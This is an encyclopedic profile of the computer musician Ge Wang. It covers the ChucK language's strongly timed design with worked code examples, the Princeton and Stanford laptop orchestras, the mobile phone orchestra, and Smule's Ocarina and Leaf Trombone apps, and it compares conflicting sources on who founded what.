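# Ge Wang: ChucK, laptop orchestras, Smule, Artful Design and Stanford HAI

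## Training at Duke and Princeton, and the ChucK language

Ge Wang is an associate professor at Stanford University who designs programming languages, instruments and apps for making music. According to Stanford University's *Ge Wang*, Wang holds three degrees in computer science: a BS from Duke University (2000) and an MS (2003) and PhD (2008) from Princeton. Before joining Stanford, Wang began the music programming language ChucK at Princeton with the computer scientist Perry Cook. Wang has taught at Stanford's Center for Computer Research in Music and Acoustics (CCRMA) since 2007. In 2008 Wang founded the Stanford Laptop Orchestra and co-founded Smule, a company that makes music apps for phones. Wang published the book *Artful Design* in 2018 and has been an associate director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) since November 2023.

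Computer music is music that people make with a computer, and also the field of research that builds the tools for it. A computer represents sound as a list of numbers called samples, each of which gives the height of the sound wave at one instant. A common rate is 44,100 samples per second. A digital-to-analogue converter turns the list into a voltage that drives a loudspeaker. A music programming language lets a composer describe the processes that produce the samples instead of writing each one by hand.

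Wang's doctoral thesis, *The ChucK Audio Programming Language* (2008), dates the first audio programming tool to 1957, when Max Mathews at Bell Labs wrote a program called MUSIC. Its third version introduced the unit generator, a ready-made block that produces or alters sound, such as an oscillator or a filter. Composers connected these blocks into instruments and then wrote a separate score of timed notes for the instruments to play. A minute of audio could take hours to compute. Later systems such as SuperCollider and Max/MSP run in real time, but Wang thought they still handled time badly. General-purpose languages such as C have no built-in notion of time. Music languages do, but they hide most of the scheduling and often update their controls at a fixed rate, slower than the audio, that the programmer did not choose. Wang wrote that programmers know what their code will do but not always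 when it will do it.

### The guitarist's question

In the interview *Ge Wang* (Stanford HAI, 2023), Wang recalled getting an electric guitar at 13, going to Duke in 1996 for the joy of building things, and then wondering how to combine the two. Wang's graduate school application promised an algorithmic composition engine, a program that writes music by itself. When Wang described the plan to a guitarist, the guitarist asked, "What's the point?" Wang could not say why a machine should take over something people enjoy doing. At Princeton, Wang instead built a programming language as a tool for making instruments.

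Wang told this story some twenty years later, in a conversation about generative AI, as an example of a researcher stepping back from automation, and hindsight may have simplified it. In his thesis, he gives more technical reasons for ChucK, namely timing and rapid experimentation. But for the epigraph he chose a remark by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who contrasts an old computing about what computers can do with a new one about what people can do. This suggests that Wang already favored the second view by 2008, however much the guitarist influenced him.

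Perry Cook supervised both Wang's master's degree and doctorate. In the same interview, Wang remembered finding that Cook had turned a coffee mug into an instrument and played it like a trumpet. Surprised, Wang asked whether this could count as research, and Cook said it did. Cook also co-wrote the main early papers on ChucK, including the one that introduced it in 2003. In the thesis, Wang traces ChucK's fine-grained handling of samples partly to the Synthesis ToolKit, a library of code for making sound that Cook had helped write. ChucK absorbed most of that library.

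Sources describe Wang's role in creating ChucK differently. Stanford University calls him its author, while Wang called himself "an author" in The Stanford Daily's *Q&A with Ge Wang, father of Stanford Laptop Orchestra* (2016). Manning, which published a ChucK textbook, calls him "creator (with Perry) and chief architect" in *Ge Wang*. In *Curriculum Vitae*, Wang (2024) calls himself chief designer and architect. Van Zyl and Wang (2024) write in *What's up ChucK?* that Wang and Perry Cook originated the language together. These accounts are broadly consistent with two people starting the language and Wang leading its design.

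Van Zyl and Wang date ChucK's first release to 2004, while the project's home page counts from 2003. A working version certainly existed that year, because Wang and Cook's *On-the-fly Counterpoint* lists a performance at Princeton on 14 November 2003. The 2004 date may refer to the first open-source release.

### How ChucK handles time

*Designing and Implementing the ChucK Programming Language* (Wang, Cook and Misra, 2005) divides the language into three independent parts: connections between sound units, control over time, and processes that run at the same time.

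ChucK programmers make connections with the operator `=>`. The language is named after the slang verb "to chuck", meaning to throw, and the arrow throws what is on its left into what is on its right. In `noise => filter => dac`, a noise generator feeds a filter, which feeds the computer's sound output (`dac` is short for digital-to-analogue converter). The same arrow assigns values, so `440 => s.freq` sets the frequency of an oscillator named `s` to 440 cycles a second. A reader can follow both sound and data from left to right.

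ChucK has two data types for time that most languages lack. A `time` is a point on the clock, and a `dur` is a length of time. Subtracting one time from another gives a duration, and adding a duration to a time gives a later time. A programmer can define a beat as `500::ms` and a bar as four beats, or use durations of a single sample, written `1::samp`, or less.

ChucK stores the current time in a special variable called `now`, and a program moves forward in time by chucking a duration into it. At the line `100::ms => now`, the program pauses, the system computes 100 milliseconds of sound (4,410 samples at the usual rate), and the program resumes at the next line. In *ChucK*, Cook, Salazar and Wang (2015) call a language strongly timed when programmers can control the flow of time this precisely in code.

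It follows that a ChucK program makes no sound until it advances time. Connecting an oscillator to the output only builds a network, as plugging a guitar into an amplifier makes no music. The samples come from a separate part of the system, the audio engine, and the scheduler that governs it repeats a short cycle:

1. If any process is due to run at the current time, run it until it asks to wait.
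2. When no process is due, have the audio engine compute one sample. It starts at the output and works back through every unit that feeds it.
3. Move `now` forward by one sample and start again.

A ChucK program that consists only of `SinOsc s => dac;` produces no sound. It creates a sine-wave oscillator but ends with the clock still at zero, before the audio engine has computed anything. The clock advances only when the program waits, so even a thousand calculations between two waits all happen at the same instant of musical time.

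Music usually has several things going on at once, so ChucK lets a program split into parallel processes, which Wang named shreds. They resemble the threads of other languages, but an operating system may interrupt a thread at any moment, whereas a shred keeps running until it advances time, waits for an event such as a key press, or explicitly yields. Shreds that share data therefore cannot interrupt each other in the middle of a calculation, and the programmer doesn't need the locks that threads require.

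### Two pulses, worked through

The following program starts two shreds. One sends a click to the loudspeaker every 250 milliseconds, and the other every 300 milliseconds.

```
fun void pulse( dur gap )
{
    Impulse click => dac;
    while( true )
    {
        0.5 => click.next;
        gap => now;
    }
}

spork ~ pulse( 250::ms );
spork ~ pulse( 300::ms );
while( true ) 1::second => now;
```

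The keyword `spork` starts a shred. The last line keeps the main program alive, because the shreds it started would end with it.

At 44,100 samples a second, 250 milliseconds is 11,025 samples and 300 milliseconds is 13,230. Both shreds click at sample 0. They next click together at sample 66,150, or 1.5 seconds, after six steps of the faster shred and five of the slower. The scheduler runs both before it computes that sample, so the clicks coincide exactly, even though neither shred's code refers to the other. They coincide again every 1.5 seconds for as long as the program runs, and every click falls on the same sample in a second run or on another machine with the same sample rate.

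By contrast, a program that asks the operating system to wake it after 250 milliseconds may be woken late. If each wake-up came one millisecond late, the faster pulse would be six milliseconds behind by the first meeting and the slower one five, so they would miss each other by a millisecond, or about 44 samples. A fixed control rate causes a different error. If a system updated its controls once every 64 samples, the click due at sample 11,025 would have to wait for the update at 11,072, about a millisecond later. One such delay hardly matters to a listener tapping along, but it matters a good deal when the events themselves make up the sound.

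Wang's thesis includes an example that simulates a plucked string in about a dozen lines. The program sends a short burst of noise round a loop with a delay of 500 samples, and the burst loses a little energy on each trip. At 44,100 samples a second, it comes round about 88 times a second, so a listener hears a low note near 88 hertz. The last line calculates how long the note takes to fade, roughly 21 seconds, and advances time by that amount. Another example, written by Cook, synthesises a singing voice with three shreds (concurrent processes), each with its own timing set by the programmer. The main shred picks a new vowel and pitch every 0.2 to 0.9 seconds, another generates the voice's pulses and varies their spacing for vibrato, and the third smooths the changes every 10 milliseconds.

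The guarantee covers only what the program itself schedules. Messages from keyboards, game controllers or a network are timed less precisely, depending on the size of the audio buffer. If the computer is too slow for the task, live sound breaks up, although the program can still write a correct recording to a file. A shred that loops without ever advancing time stops everything, including the audio. No system can detect every such loop in advance, so someone has to find the shred and remove it.

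Wang and Cook (2004), in *ChucK*, called precise concurrent audio programming an unsolved problem and offered ChucK as the solution. Four years later Wang was more measured, naming MUSIC V, HMSL and Nyquist as earlier music languages with some form of sample-accurate timing. Wang also noted a similarity to Esterel, a language for control systems in which programmers likewise treat computation as taking no time. ChucK's own contribution lies more in combining a single clock that any line of code can read and advance, any number of processes that share it, and a language meant for writing whole pieces.

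### Writing code on stage

A program made of separate shreds on a common clock is also easy to change while it runs. Wang and Cook (2004) defined this practice in *On-the-fly Programming*. A performer starts a program P, which may be empty. While P is running, the performer writes new code Q and adds it. Q must share P's memory so that the two can exchange data, and it must have access to P's timing so that it can synchronize with what is already playing. The performer may also change parts of P as it runs.

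Code in ChucK runs in pieces called shreds, which the performer adds, removes or replaces with short commands. If new code has an error and does not compile, the rest of the music continues while the performer fixes it. One line of code can start a new part on the beat. Suppose the music has a pulse `T` of 500 milliseconds and the performer adds a part 3.2 seconds in. The expression `T - (now % T)` subtracts the 200 milliseconds since the last pulse from 500. Chucking the remaining 300 milliseconds into `now` makes the new part start on the next pulse, at 3.5 seconds.

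Wang and Cook acknowledged earlier examples of what many musicians call live coding. They cited the League of Automatic Composers, whose members adjusted small computers during concerts, and the Hub, a group that changed its programs in the language Forth. They argued that existing systems did not handle time properly. They found timing hard to see in Max and Pure Data, where users draw programs as diagrams, and said SuperCollider lacked a framework for timing across the whole program. They were judging competitors to their own language, and the field was changing. By 2008, Wang's thesis listed a SuperCollider library among the tools for live coding.

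On-the-fly programming also addressed the complaint that audiences at laptop concerts cannot tell what the performer is doing. Wang and Cook projected their code. In "On-the-fly Counterpoint", a piece for two laptops and two projectors, they built up the music from nothing in front of the audience. According to Wang and Cook, people need not understand the code, because they can see the changes on the screen as gestures and hear the result of each. This aesthetic came from performing, and how much an audience gets from projected code is open to doubt.

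Wang and Cook presented the paper and played the piece in Hamamatsu, Japan, in June 2004. Afterward, Wang told fellow live coders that listeners had grasped the idea and asked many questions, including "what if I can't type fast?" (Ge, 2004). In his thesis, Wang acknowledged that writing code and thinking about it both take time, and that he still found the method unwieldy. Playing in pairs helped, since one person could keep the music going while the other typed. The paper was reprinted in 2017 in *The NIME Reader*, a selection of influential articles from the conference where Wang and Cook had first presented it.

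### What the design costs

Wang openly ranked flexibility and readability above raw speed. ChucK programs run more slowly partly because the language is used live. New code is compiled during a performance, so the compiler has to be quick and skips many of the optimisations that would make programs run faster. It produces instructions for a virtual machine, a program that carries them out one by one, which is slower than running code made directly for the processor. A shred that acts on every sample goes through this process 44,100 times a second.

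Since 2012 programmers have been able to move heavy calculation into plug-ins called Chugins, usually written in C or C++. They compile these to machine code, and ChucK loads them as new units. Another extension, FaucK, lets a ChucK program include code in Faust, a compact language for audio processing, and control the result with ChucK's timing. Both provide speed where a piece needs it, but they work against one of Wang's aims, which was to let people build new sound units inside ChucK, where they could inspect and change them. A musician who writes a Chugin has to know a second language. Faster computers have also eased the speed problem. Van Zyl and Wang report that ChucK runs at least three times as fast since they added support for Apple's own processors.

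### Awards and later versions

The 2003 paper won the International Computer Music Association's best presentation award, which conference attendees chose by vote from 80 talks. In 2004 the same award went, from 210 talks, to a presentation of the Audicle, a graphical environment for editing ChucK code and watching its shreds run. ChucK was also joint winner that year of an open-source software competition at the ACM Multimedia conference, where a jury chose among ten projects. These prizes are evidence that specialists liked the idea, but the Princeton Laptop Orchestra, which took up ChucK as a main teaching tool, is better evidence of its use in classrooms and concerts.

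Work on the language then slowed. Van Zyl and Wang date the lull to roughly 2008 to 2018 and attribute it partly to Wang's move to Stanford and partly to Smule, which drew in several of the core developers. Smule's early apps used ChucK, but the developers were busy building apps, and a few people kept the language on what van Zyl and Wang call "life support".

The revival began with students. Jack Atherton, then at CCRMA, linked ChucK to the Unity game engine and in 2018 started WebChucK, which runs the language in a web browser by translating ChucK's C++ source into WebAssembly, code that browsers can execute. Terry Feng added an online editor in 2022, so beginners can write and hear a program without installing anything. By then a group of about a dozen developers was forming, and Cook joined remotely. Version 1.5.0.0, codenamed "chai", added a set of AI tools called ChAI.

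ChuGL (rhymes with "juggle") added graphics to ChucK. Andrew Zhu Aday and Wang created it after earlier prototypes by Philip Davidson and Spencer Salazar, according to ChucK's code repository. Its graphics generators are a visual counterpart of unit generators, and they let a single program control both sound and moving 3D images on the same clock. Before ChuGL, programmers who wanted both usually had to connect ChucK to a separate graphics system such as Unity.

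ChucK's developers have worked on the language steadily since then, according to its version log (ChucK, 2026). In March 2025 they released a package manager, ChuMP, and SMucK, a framework for writing and playing notated music. In January 2026 they changed the rules for arrays and mentioned plans to let people distribute ChucK programs as standalone applications. In April 2026 they released version 1.5.5.8, which included a large update to ChuGL and fixed the logical operators AND and OR, which had sometimes returned a value other than 0 or 1. That was still the current version in the summer of 2026, when ChucK's *Release* page offered installers for macOS and Windows and source code for Linux.

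## Laptop orchestras at Princeton and Stanford

Listeners can locate a cellist by ear because the sound comes from the cello. Laptop performers usually plug into a PA system, the shared loudspeakers that serve a whole hall, so when several play together, their parts come out of the same speakers. In *Hemispherical Speakers*, Wiley calls this "dissociative" for an audience, because nobody can tell who is playing what. Wang and Cook's projected code gave audiences something to watch, but projection doesn't change where the sound comes from.

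Each player in a laptop orchestra has a computer and a loudspeaker, usually with a device for turning gestures into sound, and a network connects the computers. The Princeton Laptop Orchestra (PLOrk), which began in 2005, had fifteen such stations. In *Why a laptop orchestra?*, Trueman (2007) lists earlier laptop ensembles in Moscow, Michigan and elsewhere, and argues that PLOrk differed from them in its size and, above all, its speakers.

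### A speaker beside each player

The speakers predate the orchestra. In 1997 Dan Trueman, a composer and fiddler at Princeton, disliked how an electric violin sounded through guitar amplifiers. In response, Perry Cook cut up metal bowls, fitted them with speakers pointing in all directions, and called the result "The Bomb". Trueman then tried wooden salad bowls from IKEA, some of which cracked, according to Princeton University's *The Near Complete History of Spherical and HemiSpherical Speakers*. He later played an instrument that combined a sensor-covered violin fingerboard and bow with a twelve-channel spherical speaker. He wondered what a large group of such instruments would sound like, which led him to PLOrk.

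PLOrk's version is a hemisphere that sits on the floor in front of the player. It holds six small speakers, and the laptop can send a different sound to each. Together they project sound in all directions, roughly as an acoustic instrument does. Smallwood, Trueman, Cook and Wang (2008) describe a percussion piece by Cook and Wang that combined recordings of drums and bells with the original instruments. The composers found the recordings played through the hemispheres almost impossible to tell from the instruments, though this was their own impression and they ran no listening test.

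The hemispheres cannot produce frequencies below about 80 hertz, so five of the fifteen stations also had a subwoofer, a speaker for low notes. Several layers of sound are also hard to separate on a small speaker next to one player, whereas a studio engineer would spread them between left and right. Trueman thought clear, simple sounds would work best in large numbers.

### From gesture to sound

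Each PLOrk player sat on a meditation pillow with the laptop on their lap or to one side. A rack next to them held an audio interface, amplifiers and a box for connecting sensors. Many early pieces used only the keyboard and trackpad. Others used drum pads, graphics tablets or accelerometers, which detect tilt. In every case, a program used numbers from the device to set properties of the sound, and the composer decided which number controlled which property.

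In Trueman's *The PLOrk Drones*, players wear accelerometers on their hands. Tilting the right hand forward or back changes the volume, and tilting it sideways changes the pitch. Rotating the left hand changes the balance of overtones. Each player's sound is a stack of pure tones at whole-number multiples of a low frequency near 65 hertz, and the player can shift that frequency by less than one hertz.

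If one player is at 65 hertz and another at 65.5, their lowest tones drift in and out of step once every two seconds, and listeners hear the loudness swell and fade, which is called beating. The tenth tones in the two stacks, at 650 and 655 hertz, beat five times a second. A tiny movement of one hand therefore changes many rhythms at once. The lowest tones fall below the range of the hemispheres, so only the stations with subwoofers can reproduce them properly.

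The audience may still see very little. Trueman reports a common complaint that the players might as well be checking their email. Wang's conducting helped with this at Stanford. Stanford Magazine's *Play It Again Hal* describes a performance of *Drone* in which Wang pointed to show players which way to move a finger on the trackpad, then folded both arms into an X to end the piece.

### Keeping fifteen machines together

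Sound takes about 29 milliseconds to travel ten metres, so musicians on opposite sides of a stage hear each other late. This limits how fast a large group can play together by ear. PLOrk's players could avoid this limit by having one laptop act as conductor and send rapid pulses over the wireless network. The network set the tempo, while the players controlled pitch, loudness and tone. When Trueman first tried this, the group played faster and changed speed more quickly than seemed possible for its size, which he found thrilling and slightly disturbing.

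Wang's *CliX* (2006) uses the method. Each key the players type makes a click at its own pitch, and typing through the alphabet plays a chromatic scale. The computer holds each click until the next pulse from the conducting laptop. If the pulses came every 100 milliseconds, for example, a key pressed 30 milliseconds after one pulse would sound 70 milliseconds later, in time with everyone else's clicks. This keeps the players in time but gives them no control over the finest details of rhythm. A human conductor shapes the pitch range, texture and movement of the sound.

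Networks sometimes lose messages. If each laptop counts pulses to keep its place in a 16-beat pattern, a laptop that misses one pulse will stay a beat behind. Smallwood's remedy is to send the beat number with every pulse. A laptop that misses beat 5 then receives "6" and returns to the right place. For important messages, the composer can program the sender to ask for confirmation.

### PLOrk's first years

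PLOrk began in fall 2005 as a seminar for first-year students, taught by Trueman, Cook, the composer Scott Smallwood and Wang. It had fifteen students according to the Daily Princetonian's *Making music with computers* (2005), but fourteen according to Wang's *chuck + more @ dorkbot NYC* (2006). Applicants needed no musical or technical training, and the teachers chose students for their enthusiasm and thoughtfulness and to balance the group. Almost none had programmed before.

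The class met on Thursdays for three and a half hours. Students carried in the laptops, racks, speakers and pillows, and had about half an hour to set them up. They then rehearsed with composers, learned programming or presented their own work. Before each class the teachers copied new files onto every laptop, which could take two hours or more, so that any student could use any machine. Students also had a studio with seven stations that was open day and night.

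One early assignment was to build a drum machine in ChucK. Students found or recorded single drum strokes, wrote a separate shred for each sound, and synchronized the shreds to a shared beat. They then performed in class by adding and removing shreds live. Later projects included a cello processed by computer, light sensors that players triggered with cups, and a comic sketch with an inflatable guitar.

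By the middle of term the students could write pieces in ChucK fairly comfortably. Most preferred its text-based code to the diagrams of Max/MSP, although many people assume that diagrams are easier for beginners. The teachers admitted that the comparison was unfair, because ChucK's creators were teaching it and might not have found a good way to teach Max. In Princeton University's *Experimenting with new ways to make music* (2005), a student, Zach Marr, said that ChucK was harder than commercial software but that "it gives you a lot more freedom."

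The students gave a free concert on 22 January 2006. PrincetonInfo's *Take that Sousa! Laptop Music* billed a bigger concert on 4 April as the first public performance. Its guests included the tabla player Zakir Hussain and the accordionist Pauline Oliveros. That spring the course had 25 students, from second-year undergraduates to graduate students, and by mid-semester the group had more than twenty pieces by a dozen composers. By March 2008 PLOrk had played at Carnegie Hall and won a MacArthur Foundation grant for a mobile music laboratory, according to Princeton University's *The Princeton Laptop Orchestra* (2008).

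### Who founded PLOrk

Accounts of the founding of the Princeton Laptop Orchestra (PLOrk) differ on Wang's role. Trueman wrote in 2007 that he co-founded it with Cook. PLOrk's website names the same two founders, as does *Laptop Orchestra Panel Discussion* (2015), published by SEAMUS, an American society for electronic music. But Stanford Magazine called Wang "one of the founding members" in 2009.

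The best evidence for who founded the orchestra is *first concert*, Wang's email inviting people to the January 2006 performance. Wang named all four teachers in it but wrote that Trueman and Cook had founded and directed the orchestra. He sent it within months of the founding and had no obvious reason to play down his own role. The loudspeakers are further evidence, because Trueman and Cook were building them four years before Wang arrived at Princeton.

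According to his CV, Wang was a teaching assistant in PLOrk's first year, when he designed half the core curriculum, gave weekly lectures on ChucK and helped build the network. All four teachers co-wrote *PLOrk* (Trueman, Cook and colleagues, 2006), the paper on that year. In fall 2006 Wang became an instructor and co-director with Cook, travelling each week between Princeton and a second teaching job at Dartmouth. He and Cook took the orchestra to New York that October.

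The CV also describes the debut concert as "co-directed" by all four teachers, which is hard to reconcile with the email unless Wang meant only the concert and not the ensemble. "Founding member" fairly describes someone who taught and built equipment from the first term, but "founder" fits only Trueman and Cook.

### Building an orchestra at Stanford

Wang joined Stanford as an assistant professor at CCRMA in 2007 and became an associate professor in 2017. CCRMA is a center in the music department where composers work alongside engineers, computer scientists and researchers who study how people hear. Wang thanked Max Mathews, the author of MUSIC, and other colleagues there for help with the new orchestra.

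Stanford Department of Music's *Stanford Laptop Orchestra (SLOrk)* credits Wang with founding the orchestra in 2008, together with students, faculty and staff. Wang, Bryan and colleagues (2009), in *Stanford Laptop Orchestra (SLOrk)*, report that more than thirty people joined a one-time course in early 2008 called "Pre-Laptop Orchestra", in which they designed the speakers, chose the equipment and planned the software. The performing course began that spring.

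The Stanford team wanted speakers that were light and easy to move. After trying spheres and tetrahedra, they settled on a hemisphere, which they could buy ready-made as an IKEA salad bowl. They put five car speakers around the side of each bowl and one on top, with a separate amplifier channel for each. The three small stereo amplifiers fitted inside the bowl, whereas PLOrk's had needed a separate rack. The bowls also saved money, and the team thought they arguably improved the sound. They built twenty, enough for 120 separate channels. In 2009 Wiley and Jim Murphy drew on the design when they made twelve speakers for the California Institute of the Arts.

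SLOrk gave its first official concert outdoors in April 2008, among the carvings of Stanford's New Guinea Sculpture Garden. Listeners could hear the mix of sounds change as they walked between the twenty stations. The players had to find electricity, and they put the wireless equipment high in a tree so its signal could reach everyone.

The orchestra's first stage concert, *Pacific Rim of Wire*, came the same month. Players at Stanford performed live over the internet with musicians at the Central Conservatory in Beijing, about 6,000 miles away. *Stanford Laptop Orchestra Performs Virtually with Beijing Musicians* (Schaffhauser, 2008) reports that the two groups could watch each other on giant video screens. Even light in a straight glass fibre would need about 48 milliseconds to cover that distance, as long as sound takes to cross 16 metres of air. A real connection is slower, so musicians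 this far apart cannot synchronise as tightly as players in one room.

In May, students presented eighteen of their own pieces for small groups. In Jieun Oh's *PopcorN*, six laptops imitated popcorn in a microwave, popping faster and faster for three minutes until the timer went off and someone brought the audience real popcorn. SLOrk later performed longer works. Wang's *Twilight* (2013) draws on a science-fiction story about the last humans, and Anne Hege's opera *The Furies*, which Wang co-produced, premiered in 2022. A related Stanford group played mobile phones.

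Laptop players rarely spend years on one instrument, because composers tend to build a new one for each piece. Cook counted this among the laptop's strengths in the SEAMUS discussion. In the same discussion, Ivica Ico Bukvic, who directs Virginia Tech's laptop orchestra, warned that chasing new technology can turn concerts into demonstrations, and that real skill requires equipment so familiar that people no longer notice it. Trueman wanted both pieces that a group can learn in an afternoon and instruments hard enough to reward practice.

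New instruments also break. In 2018 Arielle Pardes of Wired watched a SLOrk rehearsal that she said looked like "an overworked IT department", in a passage that ArtsJournal's *Here's How The Stanford Laptop Orchestra Works* reprinted. The network had problems, then a laptop crashed. A violinist can replace a snapped string and carry on, but a network fault can stop the whole orchestra until someone finds and fixes it. Pardes thought the risk was part of the fun. The risk is also a good reason to rehearse with the full set-up, even though that means carrying a lot of equipment.

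### The 2026 concerts

SLOrk still plays every spring. On 7 May 2026, its members gave a free chamber concert at CCRMA and streamed it online, according to Stanford Laptop Orchestra's *SLOrktastic Chamber Music 2026* (2026). On 6 June, eleven players performed ten pieces at Stanford's Bing Concert Hall, with Wang as director and Matt Wright and Nick Shaheed as co-directors.

The June programme by the Stanford Laptop Orchestra (2026) shows how far the players have moved from typing. For *Don't Look Up*, Summer Krinsky made flashlights that play light-sensitive instruments. Krinsky's *One Size Fits (All)* uses the human body as a fretboard. Players measure positions as fractions of their own height, so people of different heights can use the same ratios to find the same musical intervals. Jeff Snyder, PLOrk's current director, had already argued in the SEAMUS discussion that a laptop orchestra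 doesn't really need laptops, and said he prefers to think of it as a large electronic ensemble.

Most SLOrk pieces give each computer a human player, but Alex Han's *Deep Space Nine* has one human improviser and a network of partly independent programs. The programs respond to the soloist's playing by supporting an idea, developing it or working against it. They also respond to one another, so a phrase can set off a chain of replies that the soloist did not ask for and then has to answer. Han took inspiration from *Voyager*, a program that the composer and trombonist George Lewis created to improvise with human musicians. Han calls the network both an instrument and a partner. The soloist's playing drives it, but the soloist cannot fully predict or control how it responds.

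The piece is hard to reconcile with the reasons for having a laptop orchestra. In his 2007 article, Trueman quoted the composer Paul Lansky, who doubted that music improves when one person can do the work of fifty and suspected that it gets worse. Han partly answers this objection, because the soloist can't just start the machines and sit back. But Trueman told SEAMUS that the whole point had been to get people out of their studios and playing together, and in *Deep Space Nine* machines replace most of those people.

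## Smule, the Ocarina app and the book Artful Design

In fall 2007, a few months before the Stanford Laptop Orchestra's first concert, Wang helped start the Stanford Mobile Phone Orchestra (MoPhO) at CCRMA with Georg Essl of Deutsche Telekom's research laboratories and Henri Penttinen, a visiting researcher from Helsinki. Its players could hold all their equipment in one hand, while PLOrk's students had needed about half an hour to carry in and set up theirs. The Stanford Mobile Phone Orchestra also credits CCRMA's artistic coordinator, Chryssie Nanou, and a group of master's students. Nokia donated phones.

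The group had sixteen players and sixteen Nokia N95s. *Do Mobile Phones Dream of Electric Orchestras?* (Wang, Essl and Penttinen, 2008) reports that the group gave its first concert on 11 January 2008, playing eight new pieces through only the phones' own speakers. In Wang's *Drone In/Drone Out*, players tilt their phones up or down to add overtones and sideways to put the note slightly out of tune, which produces the same kind of beating as Trueman's drones for PLOrk. Phone speakers are too small to produce bass notes, but the piece can suggest them, because a listener who hears tones at 200, 300 and 400 hertz together tends to hear a 100-hertz tone as well. At the first performance, some of the twelve players sat disguised in the audience until the others marched in, and then all of them surrounded the listeners.

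Wang and his co-founders believed that MoPhO was the first phone ensemble with a standing repertoire, though others had already made music with phones. Golan Levin created the concert *Dialtones* (2001) by dialling the audience's phones, and Greg Schiemer had used phones as instruments. MoPhO was easier to move than a laptop orchestra and could play almost anywhere quiet, and it led to similar groups in Michigan, Berlin and Helsinki, according to *The Mobile Phone Orchestra*. But someone still had to program most of the instruments, and the players had to meet.

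### Founding Smule

In 2008, Apple announced an App Store for the iPhone. This offered a way round both problems, since anyone with the phone could download a finished instrument. *A musical hit for the iPhone* (Boudreau, 2009) reports that the announcement prompted Wang to start a company with his friend Jeff Smith, a successful entrepreneur who was taking a doctorate in music at Stanford. They founded SonicMule, or Smule, that summer.

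Wang's CV lists him as Smule's chief technology officer from 2008 to 2012 and chief creative officer from 2008 to 2013. He held both posts while working as an assistant professor, then stepped down in 2013 and returned to Stanford full time. *Designing Smule's iPhone Ocarina* (Wang, 2009) describes the company as a place for research that could reach a wide population. Few computer music researchers get such an audience. Because this research took place inside the company, the most detailed accounts of Smule's early apps come from the people who designed and sold them.

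### How Ocarina works

Smule released Ocarina in November 2008 for 99 cents. The app turns an iPhone into a small wind instrument modelled on a clay flute with four finger holes. In *Ocarina* (Wang, 2014), Wang describes starting from the phone rather than the flute and asking which instrument would suit its size and sensors, a method he calls "inside-out" design. A four-hole ocarina needs only breath and four fingers to play and is already about the size of an iPhone, whereas a piano or guitar would have to be shrunk to fit.

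Wang cites two projects from before Ocarina that involved blowing into a device. Matt Hoffman, in the PLOrk class of 2007, wrote a piece for players who blow into their laptops' microphones, and Essl and two colleagues tried a flute-like phone.

The player holds the phone like a sandwich, supporting it with the thumbs and ring fingers and keeping the microphone near the mouth. A ChucK program inside the app controls three things.

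Breath sets the loudness. The program measures the strength of the signal from the microphone and smooths it, because moving air makes a rough, crackling noise. It keeps a running level and updates it again and again by a rule of this form:

`new level = a × old level + (1 − a) × latest reading`

If `a` is 0.9 and the reading jumps from 0 to 1 when the player starts to blow, the level goes to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.27, and passes 0.9 after 22 steps. A larger `a` reduces flutter but makes the note start more slowly. Wang's team found a good value by experiment. Blowing on a microphone produces far more energy than talking near it, so conversation does not set off the instrument.

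Players set the pitch by covering or uncovering four holes on the screen, which allows 16 fingerings. On a clay ocarina, the pitch depends on the total open area, and the range is usually one octave. The app instead assigns a pitch to each fingering, so every note is in tune and some fingerings give notes that the clay version cannot play. Players can also change the key or scale, and one scale exists only to make the theme from the video game *The Legend of Zelda* easy to play. Because players can't feel holes on glass, the circles on the screen grow and shrink under their fingers to show which ones are covered.

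Tilting the phone controls the vibrato, a regular wavering of the note. Holding it flat gives a steady tone, and tipping it forward deepens the wavering. Tilting it left or right changes the speed, from 2 cycles a second on one side to 6 in the middle and 10 on the other.

Ocarina's sound is a simple wave multiplied by the breath level, with some echo. Most of the expression comes from the player's control over the sound.

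### Sending gestures instead of sound

Ocarina has a second screen, a globe on which users hear short performances by strangers and see where each one came from. To make this work over the slow mobile networks of 2008, the app uploads a record of the player's actions instead of audio.

*System and method for capture and rendering of performance on synthetic musical instrument* (Salazar, Wang and Cook, 2012) describes how the phone captures a performance. It is US patent 8,222,507, filed in November 2009 and assigned to Smule. The phone records an event only when the breath, fingering or tilt changes, along with the time since the last event. The patent mentions an eight-bit number for the time, whose 256 possible values cover gaps of about four seconds in steps of 16 milliseconds.

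According to the patent, the gesture data takes about 300 bytes a second, compared with 7,500 for a compressed audio file and 32,000 for uncompressed sound. Ocarina's snippets usually last no more than 30 seconds, so a full one takes about 9,000 bytes. The listener's phone feeds the gestures into its own copy of the instrument to recreate the performance, much as a player piano works from a paper roll. Both phones must have the same software instrument, so the method cannot transmit a singing voice or a real flute. ChucK's exact timing matters because a late event would change the rhythm of the performance.

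A central server chooses what each listener hears. It favours recent and popular snippets from a range of places, then picks one at random from those that fit. The listener sees the player's made-up name, such as "ZeldaInRome", and their location if they have agreed to share it. Listeners can tap a heart but cannot reply. Wang thought that anonymity made people less shy, and wrote that it could be as powerful as identity.

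*Ocarina* players may be anonymous to the strangers who hear them, but the App Store listing states that Smule may collect users' location, contact information and content and link this data to their identities.

### A jury of strangers

Smule's next experiment, Leaf Trombone: World Stage (2009), added judges. The player blows into the phone and moves a finger along a leaf-shaped slide, while scrolling leaves show the next note and a music box accompanies the tune. The slide covers three octaves and can glide between notes, so even a mistake may sound funny.

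The designers wanted to give players feedback. A program could easily count correct notes, but Wang, Salazar and colleagues (2015), in *World Stage*, doubted that one could tell whether a performance was surprising, ironic or funny. They therefore asked other users to judge:

1. A player spends a token to submit a performance.
2. The server assembles three users as a jury and plays the performance on all their phones at roughly the same time.
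3. The judges comment and send emoticons while they listen, and can see one another's reactions.
4. Each judge gives a score from 1 to 10, and the performer can replay the whole session.

Users earned tokens over time or by judging, and the designers settled on two turns as a judge for one chance to perform. Every performance needed three judges, so the system also relied on people who judged for fun. One of them judged 10,537 sessions. Users also composed songs with a web editor and published more than 7,000 of them.

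More than 800,000 people tried the app in its first year. Wang and colleagues describe 160,000 of them as engaged because they had both performed and judged. That figure cannot be right, because the paper defines performers as people who submitted a performance, and by its own count fewer than 80,000 did. At most a tenth of users can have done both. The paper also gives two totals for judging sessions, in which users listened to strangers play the trombone: "nearly one million" and 631,718. The exact figure is safer.

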